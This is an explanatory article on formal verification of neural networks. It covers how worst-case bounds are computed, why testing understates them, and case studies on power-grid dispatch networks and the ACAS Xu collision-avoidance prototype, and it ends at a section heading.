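# Worst-case guarantees for neural networks: why exact optimization matters for safety, and what the guarantees show about deployed systems

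## What a worst-case guarantee says and how it is computed

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, so the network applies the same formula to every input. Engineers have built neural networks to schedule power plants, advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, and steer cars from camera images. In these uses, a network that performs well on average can still be unsafe, because its worst output may be dangerous.

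A worst-case guarantee, also called a certificate, is a proved bound on a network's worst output over a stated set of inputs. The field that produces these proofs, neural network verification, draws on formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. It also draws on global optimization, which finds the highest or lowest value of a function over a whole set and proves that no other value is more extreme. The usual alternative is testing, which means running the network on many inputs and checking the outputs.

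### One problem, two questions

Most of the theory concerns networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each layer computes weighted sums z = Wy + b of the previous layer's outputs y and applies ReLU to each sum, though the last layer usually skips the ReLU. Since the graph of ReLU is two straight lines that meet at 0, the whole network is piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into regions and the network is a linear formula within each one.

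Even a tiny network can be hard to understand. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it seems to compute the maximum to within about 0.2. But when both inputs range from 0 to 100, the worst error is 7.9, at the corner (100, 0), where the network outputs 107.9. Anyone can find that corner by hand when there are three ReLUs, but finding the worst case with thousands of them takes an algorithm.

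Let f be the network and X the set of inputs. A specification is a precise condition that the output f(x) must meet for every x in X, and a counterexample is an input in X that breaks it. Whether the network meets the specification is a yes-or-no question, and a verifier is a program that tries to answer it by finding a proof or a counterexample. The optimization problem is to find the maximum of g(f(x)) over X, where g is a score on the output. For example, a verifier can establish whether a steering network ever turns the wheel more than ten degrees in response to a small image error. Finding how far the wheel can turn is an optimization problem, as Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*.

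If g is chosen so that the specification holds exactly when g(f(x)) ≤ 0 for every allowed input x, the sign of the maximum of g(f(x)) over those inputs answers the yes-or-no question. For an image classifier, g could be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, append g to the network as extra layers, so that one procedure handles every specification of this type. They minimize rather than maximize, but only the signs differ. The maximum also gives the margin by which the specification holds or fails. For example, a maximum of −0.3 means that it holds with 0.3 to spare.

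One can also estimate the maximum with a yes-or-no verifier by checking whether the maximum exceeds some value d, halving the remaining interval, and repeating. Strong and colleagues found this inefficient because each call takes a lot of computation and repeats much of the work of earlier calls, so they built the optimization into the verifier.

### What a clean test record can support

Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The strongest conclusion we can draw from n clean tests, with 95% confidence, is therefore that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

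That is fine for modest targets, but ambitious ones take too long to test. According to Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, showing a failure rate below 10⁻ˣ per hour takes 3 × 10ˣ hours without failure at 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ hours at 99%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that the most quoted figure for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, and add that the official requirement left out software faults. Even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met that target, it would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Showing by testing that the target is met, at 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years.

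Testing can still take impractically long when many copies run in parallel. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

A fast computer can run a network through inputs far more quickly than an aircraft meets them, so testing can be measured in inputs instead of flight hours. Butler and Finelli considered this kind of accelerated testing. A controller that reads ten inputs a second can meet their target only if it fails on fewer than about 2.8 in 10¹⁵ inputs. By the 3/n rule, showing this requires roughly 10¹⁵ tests without a failure. At a million tests a second, that would take 34 years, and something would have to judge whether each output was correct.

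Faster testing also doesn't remove the assumption that the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the system will meet. Ladkin insists that the two distributions must be identical, and gives an example of what can go wrong when they are only similar. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the supplier's operating records, but the customer's application occasionally produces it, which takes the software out of normal service. The supplier's long record without failures was therefore no guide to how the software would perform for the customer. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that test sets in machine learning rest on the same kind of assumption. An attacker deliberately violates it by choosing the inputs.

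A proof over X needs no sampling assumption because it covers every input in X, common or rare. This is the main argument for using proofs in safety assurance, and a strong one. However, the proof applies only to one specification and one input set, and it does not give a failure rate for the whole system.

### Closing in on the maximum

How does anyone prove something about infinitely many inputs? A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the method:

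f(x) = 4·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 8·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

The score is the output itself, and the task is to find its maximum. Testing x = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and −1, so the largest value found is 0. Gradient ascent, which moves the input in whatever direction raises the output, also finds only 0 when it starts from x = 0.1, because the function is flat there and the gradient is zero. The true maximum is 1, at x = 0.5.

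Tests and gradient search both give a lower bound on the maximum. The maximum is at least as large as any output the network produces, but how much larger remains unknown. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) note in *E-Globe* that gradient attacks on image classifiers often end in poor local optima, and Dvijotham and colleagues warn that weak attacks have led to false conclusions that a network was robust. The gap can be large outside toy examples too. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) found proved worst cases up to ten times the worst in their data sets.

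Upper bounds come from relaxation, which replaces the problem with an easier one that includes every possibility of the original and perhaps some impossible ones. The easier problem's maximum is therefore at least as high as the true maximum.

The crudest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which carries a range through the network layer by layer. For x in [0, 1], the input to the first ReLU ranges from −0.25 to 0.75, so its output lies between 0 and 0.75. The second ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Combining the first's maximum with the second's minimum gives an upper bound on f of 4 × 0.75 − 8 × 0 = 3. This bound is valid but loose, because the first ReLU outputs 0.75 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5, not 0.

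A tighter ceiling needs a way to keep the neurons tied to the same x. Take one ReLU with input z and output y, and suppose that z is known to lie between a lower bound l, which is negative, and an upper bound u, which is positive. Add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. Venzke and colleagues write the ReLU as four linear constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·b
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

With b = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, the second requires z to be at most 0, and the fourth has no effect. With b = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, the first requires z to be at least 0, and the third has no effect. So the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, with b indicating whether the neuron is off or on. If l is positive or u is negative, the neuron can't switch and needs no b. Encoding every ReLU this way and adding the linear layers and a linear description of X gives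 a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can maximize with a proof that the result is optimal.

If b can take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve, and the ReLU's kinked graph becomes a triangle. The triangle's top edge is the line y = u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, the first ReLU has l = −0.25 and u = 0.75, so its output can be at most 0.75x. The second ReLU enters f with a minus sign, so the solver makes its output as small as the constraints allow, which in this case is its true value. The problem is then to maximize 3x − 8·max(0, x − 0.5), which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at x = 0.5.

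Running the real network at x = 0.5 gives 1, which raises the lower bound on the maximum from 0 to 1. The maximum is now known to lie between 1 and 1.5.

Branch and bound closes the rest of the gap. It splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. Split on the first ReLU:

- If it is off, x is at most 0.25 and the first term vanishes. The second term is never positive, so f is at most 0. That is below the floor of 1, and this part needs no more attention.
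- If it is on, x is at least 0.25 and the first term is exactly 4(x − 0.25). The linear program now gives a ceiling of 1, at x = 0.5.

The floor and ceiling are now both 1, which proves that 1 is the maximum. On a larger network, the algorithm keeps splitting, one neuron at a time, and discards any part whose ceiling is below the best output found so far. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers that had seemed quite different, including the influential Reluplex, all fit this pattern. If a solver runs out of time, its ceiling is still valid, as Venzke and colleagues note. Li and colleagues deliberately stop once the floor and ceiling are within a chosen distance ε of each other.

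Random tests would easily find the bump in this example, because f is positive on half of the interval. The bump can be made narrower by replacing the weights 4 and −8 with 1/w and −2/w and letting the first ReLU switch on at 0.5 − w. The peak is still 1 at x = 0.5, but f is now positive only within a distance w of it. With w at half a billionth, a random test has one chance in a billion of producing a positive output. The first linear relaxation now gives a ceiling of about 500 million, but the same single split still proves that the maximum is exactly 1. Trained networks rarely contain weights in the billions, though slopes do multiply from layer to layer. The rarity of a failure determines how many random tests it takes to find, but it need not affect how much computation the proof takes.

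A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. (Strong and colleagues instead call a verifier complete if it never reports a violation that isn't there.) For example, the specification that f stays at or below 1.2 on [0, 1] is true, but the linear relaxation alone gives an upper bound of 1.5 and cannot decide it. The relaxation is therefore incomplete, although it is sound. Adding branching makes the method complete.

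### What it costs

Complete verification can take a lot of computation. If k neurons can each be on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. Pruning usually removes most of them, but deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that no algorithm can do it for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

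The proof uses ReLUs to encode logic. Bollig presents it with 3SAT, the standard puzzle of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. The encoding represents true as 1 and false as 0. For three such values, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up one such term per clause, so its output reaches the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A few more ReLUs rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

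Checking a counterexample only requires running the network on it. There is generally no similarly short evidence that no counterexample exists, and a proof may have to go through an enormous number of cases.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also studied the simplest exact method, which lists all the linear regions. For d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons, its running time grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, and under a standard assumption no method is essentially faster on every network. Because d is in the exponent, exact computation is far more promising for a controller with five inputs than for a network that takes camera images with thousands of pixels.

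*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the difficulty of exact verification does not always depend on finely tuned weights and can persist after small random changes to them. In its setting, an adversary picks a network with a single hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and random noise of about 0.0005 then shifts every weight. Under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on all such networks. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the theorem gives no reason to think so. Their difficulty has to be measured, and competitions between verifiers show that it varies considerably across benchmarks.

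### The conditions on every guarantee

Suppose the verifier finishes and reports that the specification holds over X. What follows about the system in use is a conditional statement. The output will be acceptable if all of these are true:

1. The inputs stay in X. This asks less than testing does. A test record is a guide only if the whole distribution of inputs matches, whereas a proof needs each input to lie inside a set, and software can sometimes check that as it runs. For an input outside X the proof offers nothing.

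2. The specification captures what people want. Bollig observes that nobody can write down precisely when a picture shows a dog, and that if we could, we would probably not need the network. What people can write down is narrower, for instance that small changes to a picture leave its label alone. A network can meet that condition with the wrong label throughout.

3. Any model of the plant is right. The plant is the physical system that a controller steers, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. A claim about what happens over time, say that two aircraft never come too close, depends on equations of motion as well as on the network, and an error in those equations passes straight into the guarantee.

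4. The deployed network computes f. The proof is about a formula, often with exact real numbers. The deployed network is that formula as it runs, in a particular number format on particular hardware and software, and its outputs can differ.

5. The verifier made no error. It is itself a program, and a small slip can be enough. In the worked example, suppose a bug set the first ReLU's upper bound u to 0.2 instead of 0.75. The constraints would then silently exclude every x above 0.45, and the solver would report a proved maximum of 0.8 for a network that reaches 1.

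## Neural networks that dispatch power plants: the proven maximum error against the tested one

An electricity grid operator has to decide how much power each plant produces. Production must match demand, every generator must stay within its limits, and no transmission line may carry more than its rating. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest schedule that meets these conditions.

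Suppose plant A produces power at $20 per megawatt-hour but can deliver at most 100 MW, while plant B costs $50. For a demand of 150 MW, the cheapest schedule is 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, which costs $4,500 an hour. On a real grid, physical laws determine how power spreads over the lines, so a cheap plant may have to produce less than it could because a line has reached its capacity.

The exact equations for alternating current are nonlinear, so it is hard to find a solution that is guaranteed to be optimal. Engineers often use a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow, although the grid still runs on alternating current. It treats the size of the voltage as constant everywhere, which makes the flow on each line a linear function of production and demand. Even this version takes time to solve when wind and solar output is uncertain and operators must consider many scenarios.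 A neural network can learn from solved examples to predict the schedule for a given demand, and Venzke and colleagues cite work in which this was about 100 times faster than a conventional solver. However, Li and colleagues observe that the adoption of neural networks in power grids has been slow.

### The largest violation as an optimization problem

The networks that Venzke and colleagues studied take the demand at every load and predict the production of every generator except one. The remaining generator sits at the "slack bus" (a bus is a node of the grid) and supplies whatever the others don't, so its error is the sum of their errors.

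If a network answers the small problem above with 103 MW from A and 47 MW from B, it breaks A's limit by 3 MW. For a given demand pattern, the generator violation is the largest amount by which any generator leaves its permitted range, or 0 if none does. The line violation is defined similarly, with the flows computed by multiplying production and demand by fixed matrices. Everything here is linear except the ReLUs and picking the largest value, and 0–1 variables can encode both. The solver treats the demands as unknowns and looks for the pattern with the largest violation. It returns that pattern, so an engineer can run it through the network and see the violation.

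Bounding the distance from the true optimum is harder because the optimal schedule changes with demand and is itself the solution to an optimization problem, which puts one problem inside another. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions can replace the inner problem because they identify an optimal schedule without any search. In the example, they amount to the existence of a price, $50, that is consistent with each plant's output. Plant B's cost equals the price, so it can run partly loaded, while plant A costs less, so it runs at full power. Any schedule that meets demand, respects the limits and has such a price is optimal, and because the problem is linear, every optimal schedule has one. When lines reach capacity, the price differs from bus to bus.

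Each limit in these conditions has a multiplier, which is the saving from relaxing the limit by one unit. For plant A's limit it is $30, the difference between the two plants' costs. Either the schedule has reached the limit or the multiplier is zero. A 0–1 variable and a large constant M can express this choice in linear form. Replacing the inner problem with these conditions lets a single mixed-integer linear program find the demand pattern for which the network's schedule and the optimal one are farthest apart. Another version finds the largest excess cost. Cost alone can mislead, though, because a schedule that breaks a limit can cost less than the true optimum, as the faulty schedule of 103 and 47 MW does at $4,410.

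### What 100,000 samples missed

The experiments used seven standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, Venzke and colleagues drew 100,000 demand patterns, solved the optimal power flow for each, and used 80% of the results for training and the rest for testing. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 80% of the weights set to zero during training, which makes the later optimization easier. Each figure below is a mean over five networks trained for the same grid.

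The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, 19 generators and a maximum total load of 4,242 MW. On the test data, the generator violation averaged 8.21 MW, or about 0.2% of that load. The worst generator violation in the training and test data was 149.4 MW, but the mixed-integer program found a maximum of 997.8 MW, or 23.5% of the maximum load. For lines, the worst violation in the data was 15.6 MW, and the program found a maximum of 510.8 MW.

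| Buses | Generators: worst in data (MW) | Generators: program's maximum (MW) | Lines: worst in data (MW) | Lines: program's maximum (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

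For generators, the ratio of the proven maximum to the worst case in the data rises steadily with grid size, from 1.1 to 7.7. For lines, the ratio can far exceed the factor of ten mentioned earlier, reaching 32.7 on the 118-bus grid. On the 57-bus grid, however, no demand pattern in the input set overloads any line, according to the program.

The proven maximum distance from the optimum was also much larger than the tested one. On the 118-bus grid, the largest gap between a predicted and an optimal generator setting was 35.0% of the generator's range in the data, while the optimization program found a gap of 265.7%. A gap above 100% is possible only if the predicted setting lies outside the generator's limits. The excess cost stayed small, at most 1.6%. These nested problems were also much slower to solve. The violation programs took a few minutes on a laptop, including preparatory work,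 but the distance programs for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids did not finish within three hours.

The samples fell far short of the maximum error because the worst demand patterns lay at the edge of the input set. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range of each load from 60–100% to 68–92%, all the worst-case figures for the three grids they examined fell below a fifth of their original values. At the edge of its training data, a network has examples on only one side, so training does little to correct a slope that is slightly wrong. The worst case need not lie at the edge, since the small network in the previous section reached its maximum in the middle of its range.

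Random samples also rarely reach the corners of a set with many dimensions. If 99 loads of equal size vary independently between 60% and 100%, their total averages 80% of the maximum, with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points. All 100,000 samples would very probably have totals between 74% and 86%. The input set includes an evening when nearly every customer draws full power, but the samples contain nothing like it. The 9-bus grid has only three loads, so about a dozen of its samples should have all three in the top twentieth of their range, which fits that grid's ratio of just 1.1.

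Venzke and colleagues propose training the network on a wider set of inputs than it will operate on, so that the poorly fitted edge lies outside the operating range. The shrinking experiment supports this. However, good guarantees up to 100% load would require training examples above 100%, where the optimal power flow problem frequently has no solution because the grid cannot serve all the demand. The experiments stopped at 100% for this reason. Without such examples, widening the margin means not using the network during the hours of peak demand.

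### Whether the maximum is exact

Venzke and colleagues solved the violation programs until no gap remained between the upper and lower bounds, and they describe the results as exact guarantees. Each of the 150 neurons would normally need its own 0–1 variable. To reduce the work, they took a shortcut that weakens their claim: if a neuron was always on or always off across the training and test data, they fixed it in that state. On average, they fixed 17.1% of neurons as on and 39.4% as off, or about 85 of the 150.

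A neuron that stays off for 100,000 samples may still switch on elsewhere in the input set. Fixing its variable b at 0 forces its input z to be at most 0, so the program drops, without warning, every demand pattern that would turn the neuron on. If all the data for the small network in the previous section lay below x = 0.25, both neurons would be off in every sample. A program with both fixed would exclude every x above 0.25 and return a maximum of 0, although the true maximum is 1. The risk is greatest where data are scarce, which is also where the worst cases lie on these grids.

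To use the shortcut soundly, one must prove each neuron's state over the whole input set. If the maximum of z over the set is at most 0, the neuron can never switch on and needs no variable. Minimizing z identifies neurons that are always on. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, use this test to remove or merge neurons without changing any output. Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, also require the neuron's state to hold for any valid input, and warn that solving such problems for every neuron does not scale to large networks. It is feasible for 150 neurons. Venzke and colleagues already computed bounds on each neuron to tighten their program, and such bounds can supply the proof, but they used the data to choose which neurons to fix.

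What do the results mean without that proof? If the shortcut amounts to fixing b, every demand pattern that remains in the program is genuine, and the network really does produce the violation found there. The 997.8 MW is then a valid lower bound on the worst case. The finding that tests understate the worst case survives, and the truth could only be worse. The upper bound does not survive. Violations on the 118-bus grid might exceed 997.8 MW, and the result that no line on the 57-bus grid can overload covers only those demand patterns for which the fixed neurons behave as they did on the data. (If the program instead replaced each fixed neuron with plain 0 or z and dropped the condition on its sign, it would describe a slightly different network. Its maximum would then be neither a lower nor an upper bound for the real one.)

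Another weakness of the distance results is the constant M, which can exclude valid solutions if it is too small. Venzke and colleagues set it to 100,000 and checked that it did not restrict the solution they found. That check cannot rule out a worse case among any solutions that M excluded.

### Higher loads, missing lines and real voltages

Even if every neuron were proved stable or given its own variable, the guarantee would cover only loads between 60% and 100% on a grid whose lines never change. If a storm takes out a line, the flow matrices change and the line guarantee no longer holds. In the linear model, the generator guarantee would still hold as long as the grid stays connected, because production depends only on demand and the network's weights. But that model omits voltage changes and the power lost in the lines, which the slack generator must also supply.

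In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear model with the alternating-current equations, on grids of up to 793 buses. One of their two designs predicts the voltage at every bus, then calculates all flows and generator outputs from formulas. These formulas contain squares and products, which the mixed-integer linear program cannot express. They therefore used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds a network between linear functions and then splits the problem into smaller cases. It can only check whether the error stays below a given threshold, so they narrowed down the maximum by bisection, with a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds. Whenever the verifier ran out of time on a threshold, the search moved to a higher one. The final number is therefore a valid upper bound, but it may be far above the true maximum.

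They also added a quickly computed version of the bound to the training objective, so that training reduces both the bound and the prediction error. The table shows the largest violations of active-power limits for the voltage-predicting networks, in per-unit values (multiples of a reference power).

| Buses | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proved bound | Training with the bound: worst of 5,000 tests | Training with the bound: proved bound |
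|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The 3,820 figure is an upper bound, not a violation that anyone found. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values largely to loose relaxations and the time limits. The new training made the networks far easier to verify, but it did not clearly improve their behavior on the tests, where the worst violations stayed about the same or rose slightly. Its practical benefit is a narrower range for the true maximum. On the 118-bus grid, that maximum must lie between 1.48 and 2.32 for the new network, while for the ordinary one it could be anywhere from 1.21 to 70.98.

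The bound on line violations also fell, to zero on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, which Giraud and colleagues say might still be too high for widespread use. They note that an operator can clip an excessive generator setting to its limit but cannot clip voltages and line flows, which follow from physics. In the earlier study, clipping would not always have worked even for generators. For 18 of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack bus, where the generator has to supply whatever power the others do not.

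The predicted voltages imply a certain consumption at every bus, which should equal the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained with the bound matched active demand at individual buses to 84.9% on average, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary network. For reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work, the match was 72.0%, compared with 81.7%. The proved bounds cover generators, voltages and lines, but not this mismatch. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) does include power balance at each bus, along with the other three kinds of limit. However, its 69 problems concern perturbations around load profiles with a known feasible solution, not the full range of loads.

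*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) addresses line outages by treating the loss of a line as an additional bounded change to the neural network's input. It uses semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization, to compute a separate bound for each line that might fail.

*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that changes the grid itself by choosing which power lines to switch off. Operators sometimes switch lines off to reduce the risk of wildfires, and finding the best choice on a 118-bus grid takes a conventional solver more than 15 hours. The network chooses almost at once, and a further optimization then adjusts the generators so that as few customers as possible lose power. The aim was to find how much load could still go unserved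 in the worst case. Loads ranged from 75% to 125% of their base values, and the final calculation used the alternating-current equations, so the study covers all three earlier omissions.

Chevalier and colleagues gave up the upper bound by searching for bad cases with a local optimizer, which cannot show that nothing worse exists. For all 12 networks, the largest with almost 10 million parameters, the search found more unserved load than the worst of 100 random samples, from about 15% more to 3.6 times as much. A hundred samples is a weak comparison, but the search took only about 30 seconds even on the largest network.

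Network design can also avoid part of the problem. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks with repair or completion layers that turn the raw output into a feasible schedule. These networks then need a guarantee mainly for the quality of that schedule, such as its cost.

### How close gradient search comes

The ratios that Venzke and colleagues report compare the maximum error found by an optimizer with the largest error found in random samples. A tester who searches for failures, as Chevalier and colleagues did, will usually get closer to the true maximum than random sampling does. Strong and colleagues measured how close such a search gets on networks from three other applications.

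The researchers tested three exact methods on 785 queries, with a limit of two hours per query. The goal in 360 queries was to find the largest value of a score on the output over an input set, and in the other 425 it was to find the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong output. The queries covered 45 collision-avoidance networks, three networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from 128-pixel images, and four that recognize handwritten digits. The first method, MarabouOpt, is the researchers' own optimizer, built into the verifier Marabou. The second, MIPVerify, uses mixed-integer programming, and the third calls Marabou repeatedly in a bisection.

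Between them, the three methods solved 522 queries, or about two thirds. No method was best on every type of query. MIPVerify solved all 180 taxiway queries, while MarabouOpt solved 271 of the 405 collision-avoidance queries against 228 for MIPVerify. The digit networks were hardest, and the best method solved 61 of their 200 queries. Among the solved digit queries, robustness varied widely within a single network. Changing the pixels by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough to cause an error on one image, while another image needed a change of 0.048.

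Strong and colleagues compared the exact answers to the queries about the largest output with those from three kinds of gradient search. One takes a single step to the edge of the input set, one takes many small steps, and the third, L-BFGS, also estimates how the gradient changes. L-BFGS came closest to the true maximum overall. The searches typically finished within a second, and many of their answers nearly matched the exact ones, but in some cases the gap was substantial. Strong and colleagues conclude that approximate methods may often be "close enough" where no guarantee is needed.

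That is reasonable advice for finding faults in a network before deploying it. But the comparison probably makes gradient search look better than it is, because the true maximum is known only for queries that an exact method could solve. On the collision-avoidance queries about the largest output, the most successful exact method solved just 97 of 180. We don't know how far the searches fell short on the unsolved queries, and those may well be where a search is most likely to get stuck.

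On much larger networks, search may be the only practical option. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, tested gradient methods on networks with up to eight layers of 10,000 neurons. When progress stalls, these methods restart from a randomly shifted copy of the best input found so far. As the networks grew, they began to outperform a method that solves a linear program in every region it visits. Despite the title, the test networks had random, untrained weights. Tong and colleagues ranked the methods by the best output each found in up to two hours, so the results don't show how far any method was from the true maximum.

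## Aircraft collision avoidance: correct single decisions and unsafe flights

The 45 collision-avoidance networks that Strong and colleagues used come from a research prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. These networks are among the most popular benchmarks for verifiers, and researchers have proved many statements about their individual outputs. But the system is meant to keep aircraft apart over a whole flight. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that it does and found flights that end in collisions.

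### A table replaced by 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance equipment that large commercial aircraft must carry today. Its designers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Instead of writing avoidance rules by hand, they computed in advance how good each action is in each state and stored the results in a lookup table. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the table for ACAS Xu takes more than 2 GB, while neural networks that approximate it take less than 3 MB. The difference matters because avionics computers have little memory. The latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

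Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to a network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use. There are five possible advisories and nine time values, so there are 45 networks. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and outputs a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

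Katz and colleagues call these networks an early prototype and note that the development of ACAS Xu itself had focused on the lookup table, so a fault in the networks is not a fault in equipment that aircraft carry.

### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex searches for a counterexample with an extended version of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, for its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows the second to differ from the ReLU of the first.

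Katz and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Reluplex checks whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and the sum then requires the first neuron's value after the ReLU to be 0.5 as well. That neuron's value before the ReLU is still 0, which violates the ReLU, so Reluplex raises this value to 0.5, which forces x to be 0.5. The second neuron now has −0.5 before the ReLU and 0 after it, which is correct. All the constraints are satisfied, and the search ends without considering separate cases for any neuron.

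Reluplex splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible ranges of other neurons, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled the state of the rest. In a test of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit on each, Reluplex solved them all, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three. However, Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

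### Ten properties of single decisions

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on up to 45, for a total of 171 checks. They proved the property in 130 checks, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in five.

Property 3 requires that the networks not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead is flying toward the own aircraft and both aircraft are flying fast. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks it checked satisfy this property, taking about 11 minutes per network on average.

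Property 8 concerns one network, used when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. If the intruder is roughly behind and on a similar heading, the network should output either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which it outputs neither. The lookup table gives a different answer for that input, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Other checks took longer, such as the 50-hour proof of property 6, which states that one network outputs "clear of conflict" for a sufficiently distant intruder.

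Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were to property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification rather than the networks.

These properties are still widely used. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 186 problems based on them, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses property 2 to test a method that bounds the probability of a violation. However, it describes the property as requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the *best* advisory, which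 is nearly the opposite of the original. The meaning of the resulting probabilities depends on which version the software checked.

### Why correct decisions can add up to a collision

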